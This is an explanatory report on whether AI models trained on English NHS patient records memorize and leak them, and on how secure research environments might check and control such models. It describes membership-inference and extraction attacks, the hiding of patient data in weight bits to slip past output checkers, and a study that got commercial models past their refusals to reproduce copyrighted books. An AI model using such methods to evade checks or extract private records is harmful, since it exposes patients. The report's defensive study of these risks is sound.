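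Removing identifiers before training would have prevented much of this, though probably not all. The researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the notes and found 30 items that their automatic detection tool had missed, 23 of which only gave the patient's sex. They also found 98 other details that de-identification software does not look for, including 19 histories of substance use and two descriptions of family trauma. Many were less sensitive, such as 32 statements that a relative had supplied the medical history, but a list of such details could still help an acquaintance recognise a patient.

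Developers often stop training when a model no longer improves on new patients, partly to prevent it from memorizing its training data. In the Yale experiment, this helped only to a degree. Memorization had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, but the model kept improving until the seventh. By then it reproduced 7.5% of the notes by the 30-token measure, compared with 11.6% by the tenth pass. Fine-tuning had raised the Llama model's rate of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%, a gain a hospital would want to keep.

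Language models also retain notes used earlier in training. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model built by continuing a general model's training on hospital notes and other texts. Given 50 tokens of a note, Me-LLaMA reproduced a run of 30 more in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the original general model.

*Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) found memorization in models that generate medical images too. Smaller models and larger datasets reduced it, and excessive training increased it. A national collection of linked scans would need its own tests, because results for medical codes are weak evidence about images.

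### Patients whom the average hides

All the averages above could be low even if a few patients were badly exposed. Knolle and colleagues examined this with membership inference on seven medical datasets, which included X-rays, mammograms, heart tracings and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on different random halves of the patients, so each patient's record was used to train about 100 models and left out of about 100 others. This let them measure, for each patient, how reliably the models' answers revealed whether that patient's record had been used in training.

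Averaged over all patients, the attack did little better than guessing. But against the same models, it succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients in every dataset. An average over thousands of patients would look harmless even if a few of them were completely exposed.

The share of highly exposed patients grew with model size. On a collection of 16,523 skin photographs, the share was zero for the smallest model, 1 in 10,000 and then 1 in 1,000 for larger ones, and 1 in 10 for the largest. The collection does not record which photographs belong to the same person, so the team counted each photograph as one patient. On a much larger set of chest X-rays, the risk rose similarly, but the attack was less successful overall.

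The exposed patients often belonged to small groups. In the emergency department data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset. In the mammography data, suspicious findings were almost thirteen times as common among the most exposed 1%. A model learns frequent patterns from many patients, but it may have only one or two examples of a rare pattern, and fitting those examples closely improves its predictions. A national model would be most likely to memorize people with rare diseases, who would also benefit from it most.

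Knolle and colleagues tested models that give a diagnosis or a risk, not models that write out records, and they note that others still need to establish whether extraction is spread as unevenly. Their findings still weaken the reassurance from the coded-record studies. Stibbe and colleagues counted the patients with extreme canary scores and found no more than guessing would produce, which is better evidence than an average. But they trained only one model with markers, so each patient had one score, whereas Knolle and colleagues had about 200 for each record. A patient whose record consistently influences the model a little would stand out only in the larger experiment.

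Rare failures matter because the population is so large. If a model leaked the history of one patient in a million, that would be 57 people in England. A test on 3,000 training patients would have a 0.3% chance of including any of them. Even a test on all 228,508 patients in the Imperial study would probably include none of them.

By a statistical rule of thumb, if a perfectly sensitive test finds no cases among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 patients, that is 1%, or 570,000 people in England. For 3,000 it is 57,000 people, and for 228,508 it is about 750. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true limits are higher because no real test is perfectly sensitive. A claim about everyone therefore needs a much larger test than one of a few hundred patients.

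### How much a model could hold

Another way to judge the risk is to ask whether a model has enough room to store the records. One bit of information is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The national GP dataset uses around 34,000 clinical terms, and picking out one takes about 15 yes-or-no questions, because each question can halve the options and halving 32,768 fifteen times leaves one. One coded event therefore holds about 15 bits.

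The GP and pharmacy datasets together have about 7.2 billion entries. Rounding up to 10 billion to include hospital and other records gives about 150 billion bits at 15 bits per entry, or about 2,600 bits for each of 57 million people. This estimate leaves out dates, which would raise it. It also ignores how predictable many entries are, and a monthly repeat prescription adds almost no new information after the first few months. The total could easily be several times too high or too low.

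A model's capacity to memorize is harder to measure, because a model that predicts well has partly learned patterns and partly stored examples. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model could only get an answer right by storing it. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Across the whole study, they trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

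Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per weight and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data experiment on a different family of models and found about 0.8 bits per weight. The figure evidently depends on the model's design and the measurement method. The table uses the highest and lowest measured values.

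| Model | Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight | Capacity at 0.8 bits per weight | Compared with 150 billion bits of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 25 billion bits | 5.6 billion bits | 4% to 17% |
| 1 trillion weights | 3.6 trillion bits | 800 billion bits | 5 to 24 times |

A model with 7 billion weights could not store all the coded records of England. A model with a trillion weights could store them several times over, even at the lowest estimate, but it would not necessarily use its capacity that way. The Imperial model had 49.5 million weights, which at 3.6 bits each is about 178 million bits, or 780 for each patient it trained on. The canary was a single bit per patient, and the model retained only a small fraction of that, far less than one would expect from its estimated capacity alone.

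The smaller model's lack of room for all the records is equally poor evidence of safety. If it used all of its capacity to store complete records, it could hold those of almost ten million people at the higher estimate. A leak could also involve much less than a complete record. Helen's stroke is one code, which could fit in the capacity of four or five weights. Knolle and colleagues' results suggest that a model would memorize unusual patients first.

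Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full, then begin to generalise and memorize less of each example. This suggests that memorization is more likely when the training data is small relative to the model's capacity. In a frontier model, the records would share the weights with trillions of words of other text, and how much capacity went to patients would depend on how the developer mixed the two.

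### From small models to a frontier model

Studies seem to disagree about whether larger models memorize more. Knolle and colleagues found that larger models exposed more patients. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. When prompted with clinical guidelines from its training data, a medical model with 70 billion weights reproduced passages about twice as often as a version with 7 billion. But *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found no steady increase in exposure with size. The team trained more than 4,000 language models to run one of the strongest known membership tests on models of 10 million to 1 billion weights. Under normal training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was lower for the largest model than for several smaller ones.

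The likely reason is that Hayes and colleagues gave their larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do, whereas Knolle and colleagues kept each dataset the same size. A developer who scaled up a model trained only on NHS records would soon run out of new patients in England, and memorization would then rise with model size. Mixing the records into a far larger body of other text would bring training closer to the conditions that Hayes and colleagues tested.

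To test memorization directly, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained a set of language models on general text into which they had inserted invented sensitive material, such as biographies. The models memorized less of this material when there was more surrounding text, and they could forget material that appeared only early in training. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that examples seen later tended to be more at risk. A developer who wants to limit memorization should therefore use the records early and avoid returning to them.

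Developers have commercial reasons to use the opposite order. They usually add specialised knowledge late, by fine-tuning a finished general model, because this is cheaper and improves the skill they want. The Yale notes were added to their models this way. A little further training does not remove what a model has already learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on exam questions and compared what it reproduced from its earlier training texts before and after. Depending on prompt length, 62% to 87% of the memorized passages from clinical guidelines were common to both versions. The texts in *Hubble* faded over much longer training.

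Repetition also increases memorization. Hayes and colleagues trained one model on all its data once and another on half the data twice, so both processed the same amount of text. The AUC of the membership test was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. Comet, the American health-record model, was trained on its patients' histories about eleven times. Its developers had good reasons, since patient records are scarce compared with web text, but the repetition increases the risk to each patient.

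Even a single training pass over patient records can expose a model to the same information several times, because clinicians copy earlier notes into new ones and one hospital stay can appear in the GP record, the hospital data and a discharge letter. Removing exact duplicates is a common precaution, but it may not help much. In an internship project described in NHS England's *Investigating Privacy Concerns and Mitigations for Language Models in Healthcare*, models trained on patient notes were highly vulnerable to membership inference after a single pass, and removing duplicates made no difference. The project called for more tests to confirm the finding.

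*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) offers a likely explanation. It found that language models piece together what they memorize from similar passages as well as identical ones. A near-copy could contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and the usual methods of removing duplicates leave near-copies in place. A discharge letter that repeats last year's with a few words changed is a near-copy. A patient with a long illness may have dozens of such letters, and would therefore be more exposed than someone with a single appointment.

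Public access is the other large change. Researchers in the studies above sent a limited number of prompts for each patient, but users of a public chatbot can keep trying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models from 2025 would reproduce copyrighted books despite their developers' safeguards. In single runs on the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered about 96% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Two of the models reproduced text in response to plain requests. The other two initially refused, and GPT-4.1 reproduced text only after more than 5,000 attempts. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

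An experiment with a famous novel probably overstates how easily a patient's history could be extracted. The web contains many copies and quotations of the book, and anyone can check whether the output is correct, whereas a patient's record would normally appear in one place. The experiment is still relevant to health records because it shows that refusals and filters in a released product do not reliably hold back what the weights contain, so a developer who relied on them to protect patients would be using safeguards that had failed for other material.

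The risk also depends on how many times an attacker can query the model. Suppose a model reveals a memorized detail in one of every 10,000 answers. A researcher who samples 20 answers for a patient has a 0.2% chance of seeing it, while an attacker who collects 10,000 has a 63% chance. The attacker must then recognize the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. That would be hard for a diagnosis such as depression, which the model also produces for patients who never had it. It would be much easier for a passage of a letter that includes details the attacker already knows. Unlimited queries therefore add more to the risk from free text than from codes.

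Only tests on a frontier model itself could settle how much these factors matter together, but the most informative method takes the most computation. Knolle and colleagues found the exposed patients by training 200 models for each dataset, each with about 1.5 million weights. Hayes and colleagues needed thousands of models with up to a billion weights. No developer will train a frontier model 200 times for this purpose. A developer could still plant canaries before a single training run, compare training patients with held-out ones, and report the extreme cases as well as the average. The results would show whether the model leaked under the attacks the developer tried, but could not rule out that other attacks would put some of the 57 million people at risk.

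## Whether a trained model may leave the secure environment

A developer who trained a model on NHS England's platform would have to submit it for output checking before taking it out, as the Takayasu team did with its tables. Checkers have good rules for tables, but few of those rules work on model weights.

### How a checker examines a table

Suppose a researcher counts 12 women in Helen Marsh's district who were born in 1958 and have a diagnosis of depression. The checker compares the count with a minimum, because a count of one or two might let a neighbour work out who the patients are. NHS England hides counts below ten, so this one passes.

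A table can pass that test and still reveal private information about people. If it shows that all 15 patients at a clinic have hepatitis C, anyone who knows that a friend attends the clinic learns the friend's diagnosis. Statisticians call this class disclosure, and checkers look for groups in which everyone or no one has the condition.

Differencing is harder to spot. Suppose the researcher later repeats the depression count without women who had a hip replacement in May 2019, and gets 11. Neither table identifies anyone by itself, but subtracting one count from the other shows that exactly one woman in the group had the operation that month and has depression. The group has only about a thousand women, so Helen is probably the only one who had the operation that month, and a colleague who remembers it can infer that she has depression.

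Rounding to the nearest five hides this difference, because 12 and 11 both become 10, but it would not hide the difference between 13 and 12, which become 15 and 10. The checker also has to remember the earlier table, which another team may have released months before. According to *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022), automatic tools that apply fixed rules cannot deal with differencing. The paper's toolkit, SACRO, runs automated checks on tables, plots and statistical models, then the researcher chooses a remedy and a human checker approves it.

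Some outputs need much less scrutiny. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, explain that checkers divide statistics into safe and unsafe kinds. Tables of counts are unsafe, so someone must check each one. Regression coefficients, which might estimate how much each extra year of age adds to the risk of a stroke, are safe. No coefficient belongs to one patient, and adding a patient changes all of them slightly, so subtracting one set of results from another reveals nothing. The exception is a regression with only one or two yes-or-no variables, which reproduces a table of averages, but a checker can easily recognise it.

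### The same check on a 14-gigabyte file

A neural network's weights resemble regression coefficients in that they summarise many patients, and adding one more patient changes them all. Ritchie and colleagues accept that trained models seem at first to belong with the safe statistics, but they give several reasons for treating them differently. A very large regression has about a hundred coefficients, whereas a machine learning model can have millions, so it can fit unusual patients closely. Some models, such as support vector machines, also store some of their training records because they need them to make predictions.

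The models that interest AI companies are far larger still. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, makes a 14-gigabyte file. A checker who read one weight per second would need about 220 years to finish, and would not have found a single count of patients to compare with the minimum. Each part of the check runs into trouble:

| What the checker looks for | In a table | In the model file | Possible substitute |
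|---|---|---|---|
| Small counts | Hide counts below ten | The file has no counts | Limit the type of model and its settings |
| Groups that are all alike | Look for 0% and 100% | The file does not list groups | Query the model about small groups |
| Differencing | Compare with earlier tables | Subtracting weights reveals little, but users can compare the answers of two versions | Attack the versions together |
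| Concealed records | Read the file | Nobody can see them | Have staff run the training code themselves |

Updating a model allows a new form of differencing. Suppose one version is trained on Helen's record and the next is not, because she has objected to its use. Someone could ask both versions the same question about her and compare the answers. For most patients, the effect of one record would probably be too small to notice, and other changes in the training data would obscure it. But a checker who tested each version separately would not have examined this risk.

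Researchers could hide records more easily in a model than in a table. Ritchie and colleagues consider deliberate concealment a negligible risk for traditional statistics, because it takes a lot of effort for little reward. But if a researcher replaced only the last of the 16 bits in each of a model's weights, the model would probably answer much as before, and the file would carry 7 billion bits of hidden data. At the earlier estimate of 2,600 bits a person, that is enough for the coded records of about 2.7 million people. Data scientists have demonstrated ways of hiding data in models, but Ritchie and colleagues found no clear guidance on how the manager of a secure environment should look for it. The threat is realistic, since the UK Biobank sellers got tables past a platform by altering them slightly.

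Ritchie and colleagues suggest several controls that do not require reading the weights. An environment could allow only its most trusted researchers to train models, require them to show that specific code produced the model file, or send the code and model to an independent reviewer. These controls take more work than checking a table. But a research team may produce hundreds of tables and only one final model, so a detailed review is practical.

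### Attacking a model before its release

Even if nobody can read a model, a checker can test it by attacking it. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reported that secure environments had no mature process for such attacks and relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate. It also warned that a model may be unsafe even if a checker sees nothing disclosive in it.

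Two publicly funded British projects tried to fill the gap. One, GRAIMatter, drew up rules for releasing models, which Emily Jefferson and colleagues published as the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022). The project ran workshops with members of the public, examined the legal position, and recommended software to measure risk, technical and legal controls under each of the Five Safes, and training for staff and researchers (Jefferson, *GRAIMatter*, 2022). Ritchie and colleagues, several of whom worked on the project, add that even careful, well-trained researchers can miss a risk, so the project team also wanted a machine learning expert to check each model.

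The software became SACRO-ML, a companion to the SACRO toolkit for tables. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes checks at two stages. Before training, the package warns researchers about risky settings. For instance, a decision tree sorts patients into groups by a series of questions, and standard software lets a group contain a single patient. The environment's staff can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers cannot edit. This minimum is the closest equivalent to a minimum cell count, but a neural network has no such groups.

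After training, the package attacks the model. One test blanks out one entry in a patient's record, such as smoking status, and tries every possible value. If one value makes the model clearly more confident in its prediction, the test guesses that value. Otherwise it makes no guess. The package runs the test on patients in the training data and on held-out patients, then divides the first group's success rate by the second's. If the test correctly fills in the blank for 30 in 1,000 training patients and 20 in 1,000 held-out patients, the ratio is 1.5. Smith and colleagues treat any ratio above 1 as a leak. In a small sample the ratio could exceed 1 by chance, so a checker would need to know how many patients the test covered.

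Another attack tests membership, meaning whether a patient's records were in the training data, under conditions that favour the attacker. It learns from the model's own answers, with labels showing which patients were in the data, which an outsider would have to guess. Smith and colleagues chose such a severe test because an environment cannot control which new attacks people invent after a release. Their concern is sound, but the test examines the model's answers, so it does not show the most someone could learn by inspecting the weights. The package also includes the kind of membership test that Hayes and colleagues ran at scale.

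*Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI in Sensitive Healthcare Data*, by Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues, summarises workshops funded by DARE UK, a programme for research on sensitive data. Data providers at the workshops ranked attack tests first and legal agreements and licences last among six considerations in deciding whether to release a model. Most also said they did not feel equipped to assess AI projects and needed experts to guide them.

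The same group trained three types of model without special protection and attacked each one. The attack score was 0.85 for a support vector machine, 0.76 for a random forest (a collection of decision trees), and 0.52 for a neural network. The last score is close to what guessing would produce if the score works like the AUC. A secure environment could therefore reduce risk by refusing to release the most vulnerable types. But one small neural network is weak evidence about networks with billions of weights, especially since Knolle and colleagues found that exposure grew with size.

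SACRO-ML was built for modestly sized models that make predictions from tables. A frontier model would need different tests, which would prompt it in ordinary language and search for passages copied from letters. The strongest membership tests would require too much computation. Running attacks is still much better than inspecting the model file, but a checker would approve a frontier model on weaker evidence than SACRO-ML can provide for a decision tree.

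### What environments allow now

Secure environments differ on whether a trained model may leave. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs one for data from long-running population studies. In December 2025 it let researchers apply to bring AI models in but did not let them take any model out, whatever its type or purpose, because participants' details might be embedded in the weights. By 21 May 2026 it had also stopped researchers from bringing in trained or partly trained models and weights. They may still use AI methods inside the environment if the methods are scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and safe.

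Under the May policy, a developer could not bring a trained general model to the records for fine-tuning. A team could only train a new model from scratch, which would produce a health-record model like Comet. UK LLC says it will probably widen what researchers may bring in as it understands the risks better, but it has made no such prediction about exports.

UK LLC's December policy also raised the problem that the organisation approves particular research questions, while a generative model can predict a vast range of medical outcomes beyond them. UK LLC therefore requires researchers to train and use a model only within their approved project, and audits them. Auditors can check this while the model remains in the secure environment, but after an export, the new holder could query the model about any condition in the training data.

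The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) releases models. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, staff first review the data, contracts, ethics approval and the researcher's understanding of the risks. A technical expert then attacks the model with full access to its weights and judges it by the worst results. HIC may still refuse to release it. Testing with the weights is stricter than testing through an interface, and HIC does it because people who receive an exported model will have the weights too.

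HIC also checks models before they enter its environment. It scans them for malicious software, reviews the licence and requires evidence that developers trained them only on data HIC may lawfully host. A hospital team could probably supply that evidence for a small model of its own, but the developer of a frontier model would struggle to do so because the model's training data include much of the public web.

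UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to share a trained model with others unless it could retrieve participants' data or generate equivalent data, real or synthetic. Researchers must also return the model's weights to UK Biobank, which can give other approved researchers access to them. Nobody may feed participants' data into a publicly available generative model. Read literally, the condition on sharing would exclude any model that writes out patient histories, as Comet does to make its predictions. But UK Biobank leaves researchers to decide whether their own model meets the condition, although they want to publish and may not know how to test this.

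No national standard settles these differences. HDR UK plans to develop common guidelines for AI in secure environments during 2026–27, building on GRAIMatter, and to pilot them in a few environments. Until then, one British environment could release a model after a successful test while another has no process for releasing the same model.

### UK Biobank's automated checks

Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. It was already planning an automated check before the listings of April 2026, partly because it had agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 not to make GP data available on the platform without one. Collins has since promised a temporary manual check with limited capacity, and the automated one by early 2027. Similar controls will apply to uploads from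 untrusted sources, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*.

UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), a tender notice for a contract worth about £2 million, describes the two parts of the planned automated system. One part will scan each file for sensitive information and score how much the file might disclose. The other will give the researcher a confidence score based on their past behaviour. Together they will rate each request green for release, red for refusal or amber for unclear, and the researcher's score will determine how human reviewers handle the amber cases.

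A scanner like this should stop the kind of export that led to the listings, because a table with a row for each participant looks different from a table of results. The behaviour score is less convincing, because in two of the April cases an unregistered person used a registered colleague's account, and the system would have scored the export on the colleague's good record. The scanner would also work poorly on models. The tender notice describes a search for participants' records in files, using transparent rules and adjustable thresholds, and does not mention trained models. A rule that recognises a column of diagnosis codes will not recognise a diagnosis that a model has memorised. UK Biobank would need to send models to a separate check, as HIC does, or refuse to release them.

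### Whether the weights are personal data

Data protection law also affects the checker's decision. If a model contains personal data, the law covers copying, storing or selling it, and whoever receives it needs a lawful reason to hold it. The law places no such limits on an anonymous model. The patients' records are personal data during training, whether or not the resulting model is anonymous.

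Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights contain only fragments of words and statistical relationships between them. On this view, data protection law covers a model's inputs and outputs but not its weights. The argument is more convincing for facts that a model reconstructs from many sources than for a particular patient's letter that it repeats, because the information in the letter must be recoverable from the weights in some form.

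In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected a general answer in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must assess each case. A developer who claims anonymity has to show that two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

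- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtains such data from its answers, whether on purpose or by accident

The Board expects evidence that a model is anonymous. Regulators can examine how the developer selected and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and how well the model withstood attacks, including membership inference and attempts to reconstruct records. They can also consider who will have access, since a model for a company's own staff faces fewer attackers than one open to the public. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data cannot count as anonymous.

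Under this test, nobody could reasonably call the models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Yale's notes anonymous. The case for calling the coded-record model at Imperial anonymous is much stronger, though its tests did not target the weights. The Opinion gives no numerical threshold for "very unlikely", so a regulator could accept a model that exposes one patient in a million because the risk per person is small, or refuse it because of the total number of people exposed in England.

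UK regulators do not have to follow the Board, but British law starts from a similar definition. CMS's *When AI forgets to forget* (2026), a law firm's note, states that training and using a model count as processing personal data if people can reasonably be identified from the model or its output. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, accepts in its AI guidance that a model may contain personal data by design, as support vector machines do, or by accident. Smith and colleagues complain that the ICO recognises the risk of attacks but offers only general advice, not practical tools. A checker in an English secure environment therefore has no official test for deciding whether a model contains personal data.

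Under EU law, whether a trained model may leave the secure environment will depend on whether its weights count as personal data. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation that will open health records across the EU to approved users, expressly permits them to train and test algorithms, including AI systems. They must work in a secure environment and may download only non-personal data from it. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. A company could therefore lawfully train a model on patients' records in France or Finland and then be unable to remove it. England is outside the regulation, but an English developer using European records would have to comply with it.

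The EU may also narrow its definition of personal data, which might allow more models out of the secure environment because the health data regulation limits downloads to non-personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient could do so. A developer with no key to the patients' names could then argue that its weights were not personal data in its hands, even though Helen's former colleague could recognise her in one of the model's answers. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators in February 2026 to reject the change.

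For patients, it matters what the public or a company actually receives:

| What leaves | If someone could recover a patient's details | If nobody reasonably could |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every holder is handling personal data, and an EU secure environment may not release the file | Holders can copy and sell the model without data protection limits on the weights |
| Access to a hosted model | The host is responsible for the weights, and limits on users and queries can reduce the risk | The host can offer access more freely, but must still protect what users type in |
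| A single answer | An answer that reveals Helen's stroke is personal data | A general answer about strokes is not |

The table simplifies the case of a doctor asking a hosted model about a patient. The prediction is personal data about that patient, even if the model has memorized no one's data. This is normal in medical care, and the doctor needs the patient's name attached to the prediction. Legislators wrote the European download rule with research results in mind, and it is unclear how the rule would apply to a secure environment that routinely sends hospitals predictions about individual patients.

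A favourable legal decision might be reversed if someone finds a new attack on the model. A hosted model could then be taken offline, but the regulator would have to locate every copy of an exported model, and a developer could not recall published weights.

### Findings without the model

medConfidential would avoid the problem by keeping large models inside. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers can do all the testing for clinical safety in the secure environment, and that what should leave is new knowledge. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which found that the drug dexamethasone improved outcomes for certain covid-19 patients. Other scientists can read a finding like that, compare it with their own and challenge it. According to medConfidential, nobody can do the same with a file of many gigabytes that may contain patient data.

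This describes much medical research well. If a model discovers that a common drug seems to protect against dementia, the researchers can report the pattern, release checked tables and propose a trial. Other doctors can benefit without the weights. A checker can also read the finding in full, which no attack test on a model allows.

A rule that only findings may leave works less well when the result is the model itself. Comet estimates one patient's risks from thousands of past events, and no sentence or table would let a doctor do the same. medConfidential suggests that researchers who do not understand their results could use principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to a few combinations. This can help explain a dataset, but it would not reproduce the predictions of a model that has learned from long sequences of events. The rule would in effect prevent hospitals from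 using such models, unless they could query them inside the environment.

Researchers also object on scientific grounds. Smith and colleagues write that a ban on exporting trained models prevents others from reproducing results. UK LLC, which has such a ban, acknowledges that researchers may want to take a model out to train it further, test it on other data or use it in a clinic. Testing elsewhere is particularly important for patients, because a model that predicts strokes well in England may do worse in a country where doctors use different codes or prescribe different drugs. The only way to find out is to test it on that country's records.

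Hotchkiss and colleagues concluded that none of these reasons for export requires a model to leave. Other researchers could apply to use it inside the environment, several environments could connect so that training and testing span their data, and hospitals could send queries to a hosted copy. The group rated public release as high risk without privacy protection and medium risk with it, and rated a hosted model for clinical use as low risk. In a small public workshop, 82% of participants were happy for their data to train AI inside a secure environment, compared with 12% outside one. The percentages suggest that only about 17 people took part, too few to show much about national opinion.

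These arrangements answer much of the objection about reproducibility. A sceptical scientist could rerun the code on the same records, which is a stronger test than running a copy of the finished model. But the scientist would first need approval, and someone in another country might not get it. Hosting also limits an attacker to querying the model. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a novel from commercial models that they could only query. If hospitals used the model, the research environment would also have to become a reliable clinical service, because a hospital cannot wait for a stroke prediction while the platform is closed, as UK Biobank's has been since April.

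The disagreement is sharper for frontier models. Their developers already keep the weights of the strongest models on their own servers and sell access, so a model that left the environment would usually move from a public body's computers to a company's, and the public could still only query it. But the company could copy the weights, train them further and combine them with other data, and the health service could no longer inspect or withdraw them. Keeping the model inside would protect patients better, but the health service would have to run a frontier model itself, and the company would have little to sell. If the environment's operators agreed to release a frontier model, they would have to rely on attack tests that work well on small models but that nobody has shown to be adequate for a model of this size.

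## Ways to train without handing over the records

Developers train frontier models on very large clusters of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The clusters are in data centres run by the developer or a cloud company, so a health service that keeps its records inside its secure environment cannot send them there. The developer could bring its model to the records instead, but it will not hand over the weights, its most valuable product, because people outside the company could copy them.

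Nesta, a British innovation charity, reviewed the UK's health data infrastructure for the Wellcome foundation and found that most secure environments also lack the GPU clusters, storage and data speeds needed to train on scans or genomes. It found no evidence that any significant study of NHS data had run on the UK's supercomputers, which cannot keep the data between sessions or manage a project from start to finish.

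Training on coded records alone would take less computing than this suggests. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens in three days with 512 GPUs, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. In *Foresight-SDE*, Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues counted 13 billion events in the coded records of 51 million patients in England. At the Comet model's rate of about 1.3 tokens per event, that is 17 billion tokens. Training a model of the same size on them once would take about 630 GPU-hours, or just over three days on one machine with eight GPUs.

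For a model with a trillion weights, the estimate rises in proportion, to about 90,000 GPU-hours. It would be lower for the many large models that use only some of their weights for each token, and higher if free-text letters were added. Silverman reports in *Health model Nightingale AI powers ahead with new supercomputer time and data* that the UK government has given Nightingale AI, a health model led by Imperial College London, a million GPU-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The public sector therefore has enough computing power to continue training an existing large model on coded records, but the computers and the records are in different places. Training a frontier model from scratch would take far more computing than this grant, which Silverman equates with the computing used for GPT-3, a model from 2020.

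### Who can see what

A secure training arrangement uses technical and contractual controls to limit who can see the records, the model's weights and its answers. The table compares five such arrangements with releasing the data.

| Arrangement | Records | Weights | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an open model in the state's environment | Approved researchers | The same researchers, though the public already has the starting version | Approved researchers, unless the state releases the model |
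| Confidential computing | Nobody, while the hardware protection holds | Whoever the agreed software sends them to | Whoever the contract allows |
| Federated learning | Each hospital sees its own | Every hospital and the coordinator | The participating hospitals |
| Removable module | The state | The state, and the developer after the handover | The developer's customers, when the module is attached |
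| In-house model | Approved researchers | The health service | Health service staff |
| Released training data | Anyone who qualifies to download them | Whoever trains a model | Whoever that developer chooses |

### Fine-tuning an open model where the records are

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. A health service can copy one of these open-weight models into its secure environment and fine-tune it on the records there. The original developer takes no part in this and learns nothing about the patients. The chipmaker NVIDIA reported in July 2026 that Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were expanding a partnership to let governments and regulated industries run open models in environments they control.

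Li and colleagues have already fine-tuned two open models of about eight billion weights on 10,000 real inpatient records from Yale. Under this arrangement, the health service must trust its own researchers, any cloud company whose machines it rents, and the model file itself, which could contain malicious software. UK LLC's ban on incoming models would rule it out.

The main weakness is that the open model arrives already trained, so the patients' records come last, when models tend to memorize more. Fine-tuning in the secure environment keeps the records there, but the fine-tuned model still needs testing before anyone takes it out. The arrangement also doesn't help a company that sells access to its strongest model and keeps the weights secret.

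### Training on hardware that hides the data

Data centres routinely encrypt stored data. *Beyond Pre-Training* describes a design at the Swiss national supercomputing centre in which a medical institution holds the keys to its own encrypted storage, so the centre's staff cannot read the stored data. But processors ordinarily have to work on decrypted data, which an administrator with enough privileges can read from the computer's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping a job's memory encrypted with keys that the machine's operator never has.

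In a training run for a health service and an AI company, it would work like this:

1. The two sides agree on the training software, and each inspects it or sends a reviewer it trusts.
2. The data centre loads the software into the protected part of the machine. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Engineers call this step attestation.
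3. The health service checks the fingerprint and signature, then sends the records through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The developer does the same with its weights.
4. The processors train the model while the operator sees only encrypted data.
5. The software sends out only what both sides agreed to, which could be the finished weights or only answers to questions.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes hospitals pooling their raw records in this way. It argues that this could in theory be safe, and that attestation could also document who contributed data and how the training worked.

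Confidential computing slows training modestly on one machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed the same training jobs on eight GPUs with the protection on and off. With it on, a training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, which is 13% longer. For a 43-billion-weight model of a different design, the increase was 11%. With a lower-precision number format, which normally saves time, the increase rose to 24%. The extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in good results, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

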